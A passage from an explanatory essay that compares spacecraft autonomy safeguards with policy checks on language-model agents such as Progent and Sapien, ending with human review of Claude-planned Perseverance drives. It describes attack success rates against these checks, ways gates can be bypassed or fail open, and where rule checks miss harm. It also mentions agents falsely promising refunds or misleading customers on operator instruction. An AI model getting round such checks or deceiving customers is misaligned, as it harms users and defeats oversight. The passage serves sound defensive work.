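Progent's policies come from a language model too, which writes one for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Before a new policy P′ takes effect, a solver program checks whether

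A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If a new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of the updates needed approval. EO-1's engineers fixed their downlink problems by deleting constraints. A similar test would have flagged each deletion as a change that could allow new plans.

The solver can prove that an update does not loosen a policy, but not that the original policy was right. Shi and colleagues report that 1.0 percent of attacks succeeded when their software approved every update automatically, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

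Determinism does not guarantee correctness, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out. A model also cannot encode a rule it has never been told, and *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests this. A developer has to write the operating policy for a shop's support agent from transcripts, emails and other company records, but in one task a few of the rules are known only to a simulated client, including one about where refunds should go.

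### Checking calls instead of building plans

CASPER's rules limited which plans it could produce. Most action policies let the language model propose any action and then test each proposal, so they are more like the checks in EO-1's executive than like CASPER. CASPER's record of producing plans that were correct by construction is therefore not a direct precedent for these policies.

Action policies are in one respect more useful for language models, whose output, unlike CASPER's, is not guaranteed to follow the rules. Even a simple outside check can therefore catch many violations, as it did for the neural-network schedulers with shields.

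Checking an agent's calls one at a time gives a weaker guarantee than building a whole plan. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move her to a later flight. The agent cancels her booking, as the policy allows, but the policy then blocks it from buying the new ticket because the ticket costs too much. Both decisions follow the rules, but they leave her without a flight. A planner given the price and the limit would have found a plan containing both steps or reported that there wasn't one. EO-1's modellers dealt with the same danger by making CASPER schedule an instrument's switch-on and switch-off together.

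Sapien closes part of this gap, because its policies describe permitted sequences of calls. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy can require the agent to list the recent transactions first, and then let it send money only to a sender on that list and only in an amount that appears there. A policy for the traveller could require the agent to book the new flight before cancelling the old one, but only if the policy's writer anticipated the need for that rule.

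The results are good for short tasks and mixed for long ones. Tiffany and colleagues checked whether the policy would permit any successful attack by someone with complete control of the agent. The policy ruled out 93 to 95 percent of the attacks on AgentDojo and 62 to 85 percent on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. The agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without a policy. But Sapien allows any call that could be the next step in a permitted sequence, and doesn't guarantee that the agent can complete it.

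An outside check also has to be impossible to bypass. EO-1's autonomy software could reach the rest of the satellite only through the bridge. Progent is easiest to install as a proxy between the agent and outside tools, but that setup doesn't cover tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those too by adding a few lines of code inside the agent.

The systems also differ in what they do when no rule applies. CASPER could use only the activities in its model, so a command that nobody had modelled couldn't appear in a plan. Progent likewise blocks anything that no rule allows. AgentSpec and Reddy and colleagues' gates let a call go ahead unless a rule stops it. Reddy and colleagues also chose to let the call go ahead if the gate program crashes, to avoid blocking good calls by accident.

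The default matters most when an agent tries an action that no rule covers. Blocking the action leaves the user's task unfinished, but allowing it might mean the user loses an inbox. Blocking by default is the closest equivalent to what the spacecraft planners did, but it doesn't protect the user completely, because an allowed tool can still do harm in a way its rule doesn't cover.

### Actions that are hard to name

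Rules on the EO-1 spacecraft could refer to definite states, such as whether an instrument cover was open or closed. Some actions by language-model agents are just as definite. A refund, for example, has an amount and a destination, and a program can look up what the customer paid. Reddy and colleagues limit their claims to rules that a program can check using the proposed tool call and the recorded data.

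Much of what agents do is less definite. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support desk where a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit. A refund that large needs approval from the finance department, and no such approval exists. The agent can go wrong without calling the refund tool, by promising the refund in its reply or by claiming to have passed the request on. The refund policy above would not block either reply, because the agent's only action is sending a message, which it is supposed to do.

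In a related task, the operator instructs the agent never to say that a refund was denied, but to say that the request is with finance. An agent that obeys tells the customer something false, so the operator's instructions can themselves be the problem. A flight rule could also be mistaken, but following one never involved misleading anyone.

Code is the other difficult case, because a single tool call to run a program can do almost anything the computer allows. Wang and colleagues' rules search the program's text for signs of danger, such as a delete command or an address that isn't on an approved list. This works when the danger has a recognisable form. The rules flagged only three of the 25 programs that the agent tried to run in the category of side-channel vulnerabilities, where a program leaks information indirectly, for example through its timing.

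Sapien checks free text by asking a second language model a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. This is probably better than no check, but the second model can make mistakes, so it can't guarantee that the rule is followed. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends fixed enforcement for every rule that has a concrete definition and less certain methods only for the rest. Almost every operating limit on EO-1 had a concrete definition, but for an agent that mostly writes to people, such rules may cover only a small part of what could go wrong.

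### One spacecraft and many tasks

EO-1 had the same recorder and the same two instruments for years, so a single review of CASPER's model applied to thousands of plans. An agent with one job, such as handling a shop's refunds, can be in nearly the same position because the same refund limit applies to every customer. The experience with spacecraft is most relevant to agents like this.

For a general assistant, the right rule depends on what the user has asked for. Tiffany and colleagues point out that sending money is correct if the user wants to refund someone but theft if the user asked for an inbox summary. A fixed rule has to allow both or forbid both, which is why Sapien and Progent write a new policy for every task.

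But if every task gets a new policy, people can no longer review the rules once and rely on them afterwards, which was the best argument for the planner. Either somebody reads each new policy, which is a smaller version of command review, or people trust the language model that wrote it. Sapien relies on the model. To reduce the risk, it has the model write the policy before the agent starts work, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. If the request leaves part of the task to another source, such as "complete the items on my TODO list", Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list, so the list shapes that part of the policy. CASPER's designers didn't have to worry about who wrote the planner's inputs, because the hazards of space include physical damage to the satellite but not messages written to mislead the planner.

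A software supplier may also change what a tool does without anyone revising the rules for it. Tiffany and colleagues assume that tools behave as documented, but EO-1's team couldn't safely assume that even about a single satellite they knew well.

### Somewhere safe to wait

Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Deep Space 1 had a standby state, and many office agents can stop at least as safely. If a policy blocks a refund, the customer waits a day for a person to review the request.

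If a rule stops an agent after it has cancelled a traveller's flight but before it has booked another, the traveller is left worse off. A half-finished change to a database can do even more harm. Spacecraft engineers could specify in advance which states were safe to wait in because there were few of them. For an agent with dozens of tools, whether it is safe to stop depends on what the agent has already done, and a rule that checks only the next tool call can't take that into account.

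When a rule blocks an action by an agent that controls a vehicle, the agent sometimes needs a safe alternative. *PEACE* (2026) uses a language model to plan drone flights and a separate program to check every movement command. If a command sets an altitude outside the permitted band, the program substitutes the nearest permitted altitude. If a movement would take the drone outside its permitted area, the program cancels the command and prompts the model for a new plan. Both rules are simple geometry, so engineers can verify them without knowing anything about the language model. A drone can usually hover while it waits, but a car that stops abruptly five metres from an obstacle can be hit by traffic behind it.

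### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

NASA has used a language model to plan rover drives, and its checks on those plans are more direct evidence than any analogy. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove two routes on Mars that Anthropic's model Claude had planned. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the distances as 210 and 246 metres.

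The model worked on the ground, using orbital images and terrain-slope data. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and plotted a path of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts following new instructions. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language. JPL's engineers had first given it data and experience from years of driving.

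The output was therefore a conventional command sequence, prepared on Earth before the drive. Before sending it, the engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. They also reviewed the route themselves.

The rover's drivers changed the route when they reviewed it. Ground-level images, which the model hadn't been given, showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. Anthropic calls the changes minor. JPL describes the route as created without the input of human route planners, which can be true only of the first version, since the drivers changed the route before it was sent to Mars.

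No account suggests that the original route broke a rule. The drivers improved it using information that the model lacked, and a program checking the commands against flight rules would have had no basis for rejecting them. Missing a hazard on the route can have serious consequences. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

The engineers estimate that using the model this way will halve the time they spend planning routes. This saves time in preparing commands, not in checking them. Perseverance's onboard planner was already choosing when to run activities on the same rover without anyone reading its schedule first. The language model's route may have been checked because any first demonstration gets extra attention and a bad route can do more damage than a badly timed observation, rather than because of a judgement about language models. But the planner had to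 keep each activity within limits that people had set, while the language model's route had no such guarantee until the engineers had checked it.
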